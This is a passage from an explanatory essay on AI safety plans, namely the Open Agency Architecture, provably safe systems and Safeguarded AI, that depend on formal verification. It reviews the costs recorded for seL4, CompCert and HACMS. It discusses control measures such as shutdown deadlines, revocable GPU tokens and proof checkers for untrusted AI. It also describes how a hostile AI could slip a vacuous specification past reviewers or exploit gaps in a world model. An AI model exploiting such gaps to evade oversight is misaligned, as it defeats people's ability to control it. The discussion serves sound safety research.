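# AI safety plans that depend on AI making formal models and specifications cheap

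## Formal models, specifications and proofs, and what they cost by hand

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, checked by a computer, to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try, a proof covers every case that the mathematics describes. Researchers have written correctness proofs for programs since at least the 1960s, but mostly for small, critical pieces of software because the proofs took so much labour.

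Several AI safety plans would take the method much further. The Open Agency Architecture, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal for provably safe systems, and the original design of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), would all let a powerful AI system act only after a computer had checked a proof that its behaviour was safe. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the AI acts, and a mathematical statement of what counts as harm. The plans rely on AI to do most of this work. How much they require of AI depends on how much effort the work takes people, and three projects have left good records of this: the seL4 operating-system kernel, the CompCert compiler and a US military programme called HACMS.

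### A thermostat, from model to checked proof

Suppose a thermostat controls one radiator in one room. Once a minute it reads the temperature and switches the radiator on if the reading is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The radiator responds one minute late.

A *formal world model* is a mathematically exact description of how a system and its surroundings can behave. The thermostat's model needs two quantities, the temperature T and whether the radiator is hot or cold, and a rule for how they change each minute. If the radiator is hot, T rises by between 0.1 and 0.3 degrees. If it is cold, T falls by between 0 and 0.2. The radiator will be hot in the next minute exactly when T is below 20 in this one. The ranges account for the weather, the sun and the people in the room. The model assigns no probabilities within them, so any guarantee has to hold for every value in each range. This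 is the usual way to handle *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on.

A *formal specification* is a mathematical statement of required or forbidden behaviour. One specification here could be that if the room starts at 20 degrees with a cold radiator, then 18 ≤ T ≤ 22 at every later minute.

The obvious way to prove this is to show that a room within the limits now will still be within them a minute later. That argument fails. A room at 18 degrees with a cold radiator is within the limits, and a minute later it may be at 17.8. The thermostat never lets the room get into that state, but nothing in the specification rules it out. So the prover has to find a stronger statement: T is between 18 and 22, *and* it is at least 19.8 whenever the radiator is cold, *and* it is at most 20.3 whenever the radiator is hot. This holds at the start, and every possible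 step preserves it:

- Cold radiator, T below 20: the radiator turns hot, and the new temperature is between 19.6 and 20.
- Cold radiator, T at 20 or more: the radiator stays cold, and the new temperature is between 19.8 and 22.
- Hot radiator, T below 20: the radiator stays hot, and the new temperature is between 18.1 and 20.3.
- Hot radiator, T at 20 or more: the radiator turns cold, and the new temperature is between 20.1 and 20.6.

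A statement that every step preserves is an *invariant*. The invariant and the four cases together make up a *proof certificate*, which is evidence that a system meets its specification. A small program called a *proof checker* can check the certificate, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. Without doing any searching, the checker confirms that the starting state satisfies the invariant, that the four sums are right, and that the invariant implies the specification.

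Finding the invariant took some thought, but checking it takes only a few inequalities. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes the same split for software that comes with its own proof. The recipient checks this certificate and has to trust only the checker. People usually write larger proofs in a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq, whose built-in checker is called the kernel (unrelated to the operating-system kernel below). The AI safety plans depend heavily on checking being easier than finding, since this would let people accept a certificate from an AI system they have no reason to trust.

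If somebody opens a window in January and the room loses a degree a minute, the room will get cold even though the proof is still valid.

### Five separate costs

Running the checker costs next to nothing. Everything before and after it costs labour, of five kinds.

1. Building the formal world model. Someone has to measure how fast the room warms and cools, and decide which influences to track and which to fold into a range.
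2. Writing the formal specification. A careless author who wrote down only the upper limit would have approved a thermostat that never switches the radiator on.
3. Finding the proof, which for the thermostat meant finding the invariant.
4. Checking the model against the real room (*model validation*) and the specification against what its author meant (*faithfulness*). No proof inside the model can do either job.
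5. Keeping all of it current. If the landlord fits a radiator that takes three minutes to warm up, the model is wrong and the old invariant may fail with it.

Published accounts of verification projects report the third cost in detail, the first two fairly well, and the last two unevenly.

### seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine all the software that runs on top. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code always behaves as a high-level specification prescribes. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

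The team worked with three layers. The abstract specification describes what each operation does and leaves choices open. For example, its scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. The executable specification fixes the data structures and algorithms, and the team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The third layer is the C code. To connect two layers, the team proved that every step the lower one can make has a matching step in the upper one, with the same relation between their states before and after. Together, the two proofs show that the abstract specification allows everything the C code does.

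| Item | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | about 2 person-years |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated | 3 person-months |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| Proof linking the C code to the executable specification | 55,000 lines | under 3 person-years |
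| Proof tools, libraries and automation | part of a 200,000-line total | about 9 person-years |

The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4. Writing the abstract specification took about four person-months. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years and says the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The team wrote nearly all of the proof by hand. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from inside the project, gives a figure of more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C.

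Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took roughly six person-years, or 80% of the effort in the proof linking the two specifications. Some invariants are simple to state, such as that every back link in a doubly linked list points to the right node. It is harder to show that no other operation anywhere in the kernel ever damages the list. Every operation has to be proved to preserve every invariant, so the work grows faster than the code does.

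The four months for the specification understate the work it took, though, because they produced only a draft. While proving that the two specifications agreed, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract one and 200 to the executable one, and this work is counted as part of the proof. About half of the changes traced back to bugs in the algorithms or the design. The proof was also worth the effort for the bugs it found in the C code. Ordinary use of the kernel and an early port to other hardware had turned up 16 defects before verification of the code began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

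The effort needed to re-verify the code varied widely with the kind of change. Local optimisations took little effort. A new system call that bundled existing ones took a day to design and implement and less than a person-week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify, about a third of all the verification effort until then. The worst case relative to its size was a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages. It changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify, 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions that many existing invariants relied on.

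The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and it left out the code that starts the kernel. The team relied on ordinary testing for the handling of caches. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code and to the rules on which program may access what. In 2019, *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* still listed the kernel's start-up, the detailed behaviour of caches and memory hardware, and leaks through the timing of operations as unfinished work. In the 2009 paper, the team also concedes that a cynic could say the code now has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains", but replies that the specification is a third the size of the code and much easier to reason about.

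Klein and colleagues, who had more practice at this task than anyone else, forecast that a second kernel of the same kind would need less effort because some of the work on the first was a one-off. They expected about 6 person-years of proof and 8 person-years in total, which is twice the standard estimate for building such a kernel with no assurance.

### CompCert

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a faulty one can introduce bugs into a correct program. Leroy wrote CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, and proved it correct in Coq. Its specification is short: if CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, the compiled program shows any behaviour that the source program shows when run. The specification excludes source programs that crash or do something undefined.

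The project took about three person-years and produced 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler's algorithms make up 14% of the lines, the formal definitions of the programming languages 10%, and the correctness proof 76%. In 2011, Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* gave the totals as 50,000 lines and four person-years.

CompCert is also the clearest example of a proof that held while the model it relied on was wrong. In 2011 John Regehr and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the CompCert bugs were in a part that Leroy had not verified and in the model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler. Leroy had already called the match between his formal definitions and real programming practice perhaps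 the most delicate issue of all. He suggested expert review and testing, which give reasonable confidence but not proof.

Fisher and colleagues give two reasons why seL4 cost so much more. First, a single sentence can describe what a correct compiler does, while describing a correct microkernel takes thousands of lines. Second, a compiler is a chain of separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel depend on one another. They also cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people in the world were expert in formal methods.

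### HACMS and the helicopter

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, that aimed to protect vehicles from hackers by building their critical software with formal methods. At the start, a "red team" of professional attackers spent six weeks with each vehicle and its source code, and found serious security flaws in every one. They took control of a quadcopter in flight. In 2013 they compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

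The researchers then rebuilt the software. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or not properly authenticated, and the red team failed to break in. In the next phase they used seL4 to isolate the flight-critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera. The red team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux system on both the quadcopter and the helicopter, but after six weeks it had not broken out or disturbed the flight of either vehicle. In February 2017, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the helicopter flew a mission while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot did not touch the controls.

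These results are unusually strong because the attackers had the source code, the documentation and a foothold inside the machine. But they cover only computer intrusion. The red team could not attack the hardware or touch the vehicle, and radio jamming was out of scope. Most of the software on board was unverified, and the researchers used informal argument to connect the proofs about individual parts to the security of the whole helicopter. The properties were mostly about which components could read, change or command which others. The programme relied on flight tests to check whether the right commands would fly the helicopter well, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

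### Why the money went on proof

In all of these projects, the people who wrote the specification already knew, or could decide, what the system should do. The designers of seL4 worked down the corridor from the team verifying it. For CompCert, the definition of "correct" followed from the semantics of two programming languages, each of which Leroy could write down in about a thousand lines or fewer. Writing the specifications took care, but proving them meant finding hundreds of invariants and guiding a proof assistant by hand through each elementary step.

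The seL4 team's formal model took relatively little work because software runs on machines that people designed to follow rules, and most of those rules were already written down in a language standard or a processor manual. The team still had to settle points that the C standard leaves open. Their model lets user programs do anything to the memory they control, so it needs no theory of what users want or how they behave. This works because the hardware confines the programs. Where the hardware was hard to model, as with caches, the team relied on testing.

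No standard defines the behaviour of a power grid or a hospital. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that ARIA published for its programme in May 2026, Ammann points out that such *cyber-physical systems* (systems in which software controls or responds to physical processes) mix discrete control with continuous motion, predictable computation with random surroundings, and ordinary components with neural networks. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues listed building and validating models as a labour-intensive open problem, even though their examples, processor instruction sets and operating-system interfaces, are man-made and documented. CompCert's specification could rely on the definitions of two programming languages, but harm to people can't be defined that way. The record from seL4 and CompCert is therefore a good guide to what proof costs by hand, but a poor guide to the other four costs outside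 software, where they are likely to be much higher.

Ammann writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size and that AI-enabled tools stand to change this. AI has already begun to do so for proof, but the safety plans depend on AI reducing all five kinds of effort, for physical and social systems as well as for code, before AI systems become dangerous enough for the guarantees to matter.

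## The Open Agency Architecture and its timetable, 2022 to 2023

The seL4 and CompCert teams verified software that a few experts could describe exactly. In December 2022 David "davidad" Dalrymple, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed applying the same kind of proof to an AI system that acts on the world at large. He wanted a system powerful enough to end the "acute risk period", roughly the years when somebody might build an AI that does irreversible damage, without becoming a danger itself. The post was an early draft. Most of the detail comes from *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), which Kolly and Segerie wrote after discussing the plan with Dalrymple, who proofread it.

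The name comes from *The Open Agency Model*, in which Eric Drexler argued for separating planning, decision-making, execution and auditing in projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Dalrymple separated three jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time.

According to Kolly and Segerie, the plan assumes that training language models on human feedback will not make them safe, and that nobody will manage to reverse-engineer an arbitrary neural network. If so, it may be easier to build a world model that people understand from the start.

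### From world model to released policy

Language models close to human ability across most tasks ("near-AGIs") would begin writing the formal world model piece by piece from existing science. Kolly and Segerie picture a combination of Google Earth and two video games, GTA-4 and Kerbal Space Program. The model would work at several scales and use the fine ones only where they matter. For example, it would include chemistry where a robot is running a chemistry experiment, but not in most rooms. People would review the model line by line, in changes small enough for one expert to understand, and version-control software would record who approved each change. Some of the AI services would also search for events that the current model allows but that would astonish a scientist, since these may point to mistakes in the model.

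Other AI services, the "elicitors", would help people write the formal specification. Most of it would consist of prohibitions, because ruling out catastrophe requires specifying far less than capturing everything people value. Dalrymple gave the example that you can protect a listener's ears without understanding music if you keep the sound below 80 decibels. He proposed to write most prohibitions as rules against crossing boundaries, such as the boundary of a human body. The mathematical tool for this is the Markov blanket, the set of variables through which the inside of a system interacts with the outside. Such rules could cover deaths from violence and pandemics, but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. In August 2023 Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* suggested adding perhaps a handful of limited constructive tasks, such as supplying clean water. Here too,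 some AI services would try to find flaws in the draft by looking for futures that satisfy every rule but that people would still hate.

An AI agent would then learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error inside the world model. Language models would suggest starting strategies, and a verified simulator would keep producing ways the current policy could go wrong. Once the policy performed well, a model checker, a program that examines every behaviour the world model allows, would try to prove that the policy meets the specification. A bargaining program would choose among the policies, and the stakeholders would receive a report and vote on release.

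The released policy would be a high-level one that gives narrow tasks, such as writing a program or talking to a patient, to agents trained for each task. Every agent would have a deadline, after which its reward turns negative unless it has stopped and handed over cleanly. Kolly and Segerie suggest a minute for a narrow agent and a week for the high-level policy, while Dalrymple had thought the founding coalition might give the high-level policy decades. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that keep people safe for a few weeks, and Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on an incomplete set of rules for decades could be risky.

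### What the certificate would guarantee

The thermostat's model handled the weather with a range of temperatures, and Dalrymple wanted to treat probabilities the same way. The model would use a definite probability where science supports one. Otherwise it would use a set of probability distributions, and the guarantee would have to hold for every distribution in the set. Mathematicians call such a set a *credal set* if it is closed and convex, where convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. Dalrymple and his readers mostly called this approach infra-Bayesianism, after a broader theory that Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop.

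Kolly and Segerie describe the proof certificate as a proof that the policy respects all the rules with a probability inside a stated interval. In simplified form, if 𝓜 is the set of models, π the policy and ε the risk that the stakeholders accept, the checker has to establish that

min over M in 𝓜 of P(π breaks no rule in M) ≥ 1 − ε.

A policy passes only if it is safe enough in the worst world in the set. The result applies to the real world if that world is in the set or close to it.

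The checker would find this minimum by branch-and-bound, which splits the possible cases into groups, calculates a bound for each, and drops any group whose bound rules out a violation. AI would suggest where to split. Bad suggestions would slow the checker down but could not make it accept a false claim, so an untrusted AI could safely do this job.

### Four hypotheses

Dalrymple named four hypotheses and wrote that the plan would work if they were all true.

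| Hypothesis | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific sufficiency | People and AI can build a world model that is accurate enough, about the things that matter, to end the acute risk period, and that experts understand as well as they understand existing science | Important dynamics that no affordable set of models covers, or a model too costly to train a policy in |
| Deontic sufficiency (also "deontic feasibility") | There is a list of measurable features of the future, which people can understand, such that keeping them all near zero makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely, and available technology can keep them there | A catastrophe that breaks none of the rules, or rules that no useful policy can satisfy together |
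| Model-checking feasibility | A verified checker with AI advice can prove strong bounds on a trained policy, soon enough to win over a coalition able to carry out the plan | Proof costs that grow faster than AI can cut them, or proofs that arrive after somebody has released an unverified system |
| Time-bounded optimisation | Deadlines in training can produce capable agents that do not lock in their influence | Capable agents that carry on past the deadline, or that make changes beforehand which nobody can undo |

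Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of time-bounded optimisation, which would provide a shutdown timer, though not a shutdown button. Kolly and Segerie cited growth in the size of networks that the best model-checking methods could verify, from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. But checks on agents trained by trial and error still worked only in simple environments, and Kolly and Segerie did not know whether a few years would be enough to scale them up. Dalrymple was optimistic about deontic sufficiency largely because of theoretical work by Critch and Garrabrant on defining boundaries.

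Scientific sufficiency had the weakest support. Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. No single formalism combined the many kinds of differential equation, random process and probabilistic program that the model would need. Dalrymple was looking for one in category theory, a branch of mathematics. The experts who would have to check the model might not understand it. By Kosoy's own estimate, only three people fully understood the infra-Bayesian theory.

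Dalrymple argued that if one of the hypotheses failed, the failure would show before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". He is right about model checking, because nobody releases the policy without a proof. The argument is much weaker for the world model and the rules. If either has a gap, the checker will still accept a valid proof, as it would accept the thermostat's proof in a room with an open window. The services that search for surprising or hateful futures may catch the gap, but finding nothing would not prove that there is no gap.

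A gap also matters more here than it did for the thermostat. A commenter on the December draft observed that a program able to find such a policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem, because a policy that exploits a gap may score better than one that does not. Dalrymple expected few gaps of this kind in the physics. He thought existing data cannot settle most open questions in physics, so even a very capable AI could not deduce much that human theory has missed.

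### Which steps assume AI labour

AI would write the world model, translate people's wishes into rules, suggest strategies, learn the policy and steer the checker. It would therefore do most of the modelling, specification and proof that people do in a hand-made verification project. People would set the agenda, bargain and vote. They would also review whether the model is right and whether the rules express what they want, which Dalrymple compared to code review.

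One objection to that comparison was that people are bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He replied that he hoped the right concepts would be compact, and he pointed to Google, where at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code. He expected AI assistants to help reviewers but not to replace their understanding, because language models often produce false statements.

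The Google example is less reassuring than it looks because Google's code runs every day, which exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Nobody can test a rule meant to prevent human extinction that way. Even the seL4 team changed its specification hundreds of times during the proof.

Kolly and Segerie thought the larger difficulty was timing. They judged that building the world model would take a more capable AI than publishing papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They took the ability to publish there as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can build better AI systems. The plan therefore requires AI that its makers could already use to build more powerful systems, and they would have to refrain from doing so while it writes a world model. Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger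 models for at least a year. They thought that OpenAI's rival plan, to have AI help with alignment research, might be more realistic because it required less of the AI.

### The roadmap and the price

An annex to their explanation, much of it written by Dalrymple, sets out a roadmap that assumes everything moves as fast as possible.

| Stage | Date | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic work and small proofs of concept |
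| 2. First industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Interest from AI companies, with projects inside them |
| 3. Commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | A formal arrangement in which AI companies jointly invest more in the plan |
| 4. International consortium | By 2029, with talks from 2024 | Construction of the full system |

The plan lists what the stages need but gives no headcounts or budgets. Stage 1 consisted largely of internship projects. Stage 3, described in the annex as the critical one, needed introductions to chief executives, a public manifesto with famous signatories and a worked-out bargaining mechanism.

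The only estimate of the total cost is a comparison with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which cost several billion dollars to build. Dalrymple agreed that the world model would be one of the largest scientific projects in history but believed it would cost less than the collider. Kolly and Segerie give no breakdown, only an "intuition pump". They argue that programmers have already made Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, that a sufficiently capable AI will be able to write such games quickly, and that extracting the science from two million papers is only a bit more difficult. But the world model would have to withstand a powerful optimiser that could exploit its errors, while a flight simulator only has to convince a player who isn't looking for them.

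A later reviewer of the explanation found it "very implausible" that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the collider. Another reader's intuition, without any calculation, was that the timeline was closer to 60 years than 6. This estimate is hard to assess because both numbers depend almost entirely on how much of the work AI can do.

In May 2023, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, by Turan, Collins and colleagues including Dalrymple and Segerie, proposed a more modest plan that would start with small decision-making tools for tasks such as participatory budgeting and energy allocation. The first "world model" would be a council of experts writing down what they expected each option to lead to. GPT-4 would translate descriptions of decisions into the input language of an optimisation program. To teach a language model to write formal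 models, the roadmap suggested having it summarise existing ones in English, then training it to recover each one from its summary. Dalrymple and three others had also spent a few days on a way to divide continuous quantities into the finite set of states that model checkers need. The early results were promising, but only for problems with few dimensions.

Around the start of 2025, one of the two people who wrote the April explanation checked progress against its roadmap. In Stage 1, a team of mathematicians was still working on the common formalism, and language models could more or less write models in PRISM, an existing modelling language, but nobody had built the planned toy simulation or the AI heuristics for the checker. He counted Stage 3 as almost complete, since Dalrymple had secured $74 million over four years from ARIA for his Safeguarded AI programme and had published a manifesto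 with well-known co-authors. That is generous, because Stage 3 called for AI companies to agree to invest, and a government grant and a position paper fall short of that. The reviewer himself thought the plan would probably not happen in time.

### Chemistry, software and robots

Kolly and Segerie wrote that the world model need only cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it, because an AI that passed the check would be too cautious to attempt risky physics. A commenter with years of experience in simulating quantum chemistry replied that "only" understated the difficulty. The commenter said that simulations could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor, and that estimating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre across could take days on hundreds of processor cores.

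Kolly and Segerie had already conceded that nobody can simulate a whole room molecule by molecule, and another commenter expected specialised AI, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold, to do the hard calculations. The chemist did not think the objection ruled out the plan. He suggested that the AI only write recipes for new experiments, which people would carry out under strict containment. This may be sensible, but it gives up the proof for exactly those new technologies whose effects nobody can foresee.

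A second commenter considered a guarantee that your screen correctly shows which program your computer is running, and asked whether the formal world model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw in the computer. If it does, the cost includes verified hardware and software throughout, and the comparison with the collider looks wrong.

The reviewer who doubted the cost estimate also asked how anyone would prove that a highly efficient, AI-designed factory for making robots was safe. He found it "quite implausible" that the plan could do this, and he thought such a factory was close to the minimum that would make the AI useful.

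### How far a conservative model gets

The reply to all of these objections is that the world model can be coarse, and need not predict everything, provided that it is also pessimistic. On the security flaws, a commenter explained that training would penalise the AI as soon as it tried any action that the model could not rule out, with high confidence, as exploiting a flaw, so the model would need no list of flaws. The sceptic accepted that guarantees about actions are easier to obtain than guarantees about whole computer systems, but still did not foresee anything that could compete with ordinary software.

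The principle is sound, and seL4 already applies it to user programs. Pessimism about these programs doesn't limit seL4, because the hardware confines them and the kernel can do its whole job without trusting them. An AI that has to change the world to protect it can't rely on such confinement.

A pessimistic model can lead the checker to reject a harmless policy. Suppose the model puts the chance of harm between 0 and 1 in 1,000 for a familiar action and between 0 and 1 for an unfamiliar one, and the stakeholders accept a total risk of 1%. The checker correctly passes a policy that takes one familiar action and rejects one that takes an unfamiliar action. But if a policy takes 1,000 familiar actions, and the model allows a risk of 1 in 1,000 each time, the worst-case risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The checker rejects this policy too, even if every action is harmless. To get it through,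 somebody has to improve the model until it can bound the risk of each action at about 1 in 100,000. A system that builds infrastructure across a planet would take far more than 1,000 actions, so it would need an even tighter bound. A pessimistic model therefore replaces the risk of a false guarantee with the work of building a more precise model, which is what the critics had objected to.

Dalrymple thought this kind of plan was most likely to fail through paralysis, where the AI system does nothing. In a robot factory, conservative limits on force, speed and access might protect the people on the site. But they would do little to control the software or later uses of the robots that leave it, which are also part of the risk.

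Harm that works through people is even harder to rule out. A reply in the comments suggested that the plan needs a fine model of chemistry and physics but only a coarse one of economics and politics, because it mainly aims to stop the agent from physically hurting anyone. Yet Kolly and Segerie's own examples of what the released AI might do to end the acute risk period include a very persuasive chatbot. A coarse model cannot rule out that such a chatbot would manipulate people, so a properly pessimistic checker would have to reject the chatbot.

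The commenter who raised the point about adversarial pressure also argued that people could test on a small scale whether a model can be both pessimistic enough to stop a dangerous policy and precise enough to let a useful one through. If the idea works at all, he argued, there should be a toy example in which only mild, harmless policies satisfy the theorem. According to him, Dalrymple agreed and had such an example on his list of things to demonstrate.

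The April roadmap's candidate was an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a version of the video game built on credal sets, with electricity grids to follow. A reviewer who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year could not work out what the phrase meant, and reported that Kosoy could not either. The game had not appeared by the time of his review, around the start of 2025, and he gave the complete lack of prototypes as his main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers. He saw some hope in constructability, a less formal fallback that keeps the plainly written software and drops the proofs. ARIA later invited proposals for self-contained prototypes of the whole workflow in progressively more advanced environments, such as Atari games.

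## Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems

Dalrymple's plan needed a model of much of the world because its AI would act on the world at large. In *Provably Safe Systems* (September 2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, proposed putting the proofs into the machines an AI would have to use to do damage: computers, drones, laboratories and factories. They reasoned that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. If no dangerous machine can act without a proof that the action is allowed, people do not have to trust the AI that requests it.

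### Four devices

*Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a given specification. The computer checks the proof before running the code. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis, and early versions covered modest properties such as type safety, which rules out mistakes like treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use it for much more demanding specifications, because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people. In their plan, AI would discover the algorithm, help people write the specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification.

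*Provably compliant hardware* is a physical device that provably meets its specification. Examples include a lock that opens only for the right key and a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, that can run only proof-carrying code. Software on such a chip could no more break the rules than a person can break the laws of physics. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he meant "provable" in this strong sense, not in the weak sense of persuading a judge.

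*Provable contracts* use such hardware to control physical actions. A "smart contract" on a blockchain releases a payment only when its conditions hold, and a provable contract would likewise allow a drone flight or a chemical synthesis only when its conditions hold. If sensors detected tampering, the hardware would delete the cryptographic keys that the device needs. Other contracts would govern changes to these contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure, and the highest-level ones might encode basic human values. A regulator could also issue short-lived tokens that GPUs need to keep running. If it stopped issuing them, every AI that depends on those GPUs would shut down.

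The last technique is to extract ordinary programs from trained networks. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that anyone can verify the inside of a large neural network, so they would use networks for learning and then run the extracted programs instead. They argue that networks learn well because they are differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change to each internal number affects the error and adjust all the numbers together. This property helps during training but not afterwards.

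An AI might do the extraction by writing down what it knows as a program, as a physicist writes down a law of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only human-level AI could do this, and that by then it may be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could reverse-engineer the trained network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest testing tools for this on a network trained to sort lists, to see whether they recover the sorting algorithm.

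Sorting is an easy case because people already know a short program for it. Nobody knows whether a program of manageable size could hold a conversation as well as a language model does. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, but the direct evidence they cite concerns basic tasks such as interpolating between data points. Dalrymple's plan assumed that nobody would be able to reverse-engineer an arbitrary network.

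### Why an untrusted AI may search for the proof

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With only two symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of length 40. Searching through them takes a lot of computation, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from the rules. The checker for MetaMath, a large library of formal proofs, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

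A good guess at a proof's halfway point also makes the search much smaller. Two searches for proofs of length 20 cover about 2.1 million strings in total, compared with 1.1 trillion for one search for a proof of length 40. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at suggesting such intermediate goals.

As in Dalrymple's plan, it doesn't matter who or what finds a proof, because a sound checker rejects any invalid one. AI may therefore write the code and the proof, but not the checker. People would need to understand only the checker and the specification.

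The argument does not extend to the specification. A hostile AI that also chose the specification could pick "the program either stops or does not stop", which every program satisfies, and attach a correct one-line proof. Any reader would catch that, but a reader is much less likely to notice one missing condition in a specification thousands of lines long, like seL4's. No 300-line program can check the specification the way it can check a proof, because whether a specification is right depends on people's intentions rather than on the rules of logic.

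For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to control the specification, but they also want advanced AI to help ensure it includes every desirable property. The checker does not protect against bad advice from the AI at this stage. They also propose starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This guarantee is useful, but it would not stop someone who had tricked an employee into handing over a password.

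Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from logic that their approach is the only path to controllable AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, because a list of every state the machine can reach would, in principle, either contain a violation or serve as a proof. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so a proof may exist and still be too long for anyone to find. The argument also assumes that the description is complete, but an attacker may be able to influence something physical that it leaves out.

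### What they expected AI to do, and how soon

Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as proof that people can build a verified operating system with "gargantuan effort", and say that AI has to do such work rapidly and at scale. Their main evidence that it will is progress on MetaMath, where an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. They write that the missing abilities will arrive "soon", without naming a year. They answer the objection that full automation would take decades by saying that, a few years earlier, most AI researchers had thought the same about what GPT-4 could do. They do not estimate the cost, but ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

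In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (August 2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. They thought an AI tool might by then turn a specification into verified software in an afternoon. In their optimistic scenario, somebody would adapt Meta's Llama 4 model for this purpose in 2025 and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. The vulnerabilities had not disappeared by the end of 2025. Goldhaber and Omohundro expected hardware to be a much larger project than software.

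The MetaMath figures only partly support the forecast. People had already stated those theorems exactly, so the results are direct evidence only about finding proofs. They are indirect evidence about writing code and no evidence about writing specifications or modelling machines. The 2023 paper lists a usable formalism for provably compliant hardware as an open problem, and three of the four devices would need one to withstand physical attack.

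### A DNA synthesiser that refuses dangerous orders

One threat Tegmark and Omohundro discuss is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would block the attack at every stage. The AI would not release designs that were not "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety.

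Tegmark and Omohundro give no design for the machine, but the devices they describe suggest one. A customer submits a DNA sequence (a string of the letters A, C, G and T) and a proof that it satisfies the machine's rule. A checker inside the machine examines the proof, and if the checker accepts it, the secure hardware switches on the pumps. If somebody opens the case, the hardware deletes a key the pumps need to run.

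The simplest rule would be that no long stretch of the order may match anything on a list of known pathogens. A programmer could state this precisely in a few lines, and the machine could check it without any help from AI. But the rule covers only what is on the list, and in the scenario the AI has designed a new virus. Stopping that would take a rule about harm, and much more besides:

| What needs an exact definition | Where it stands |
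|---|---|
| The order | Settled: a string of four letters |
| The control software | Costly but well understood, as with seL4 |
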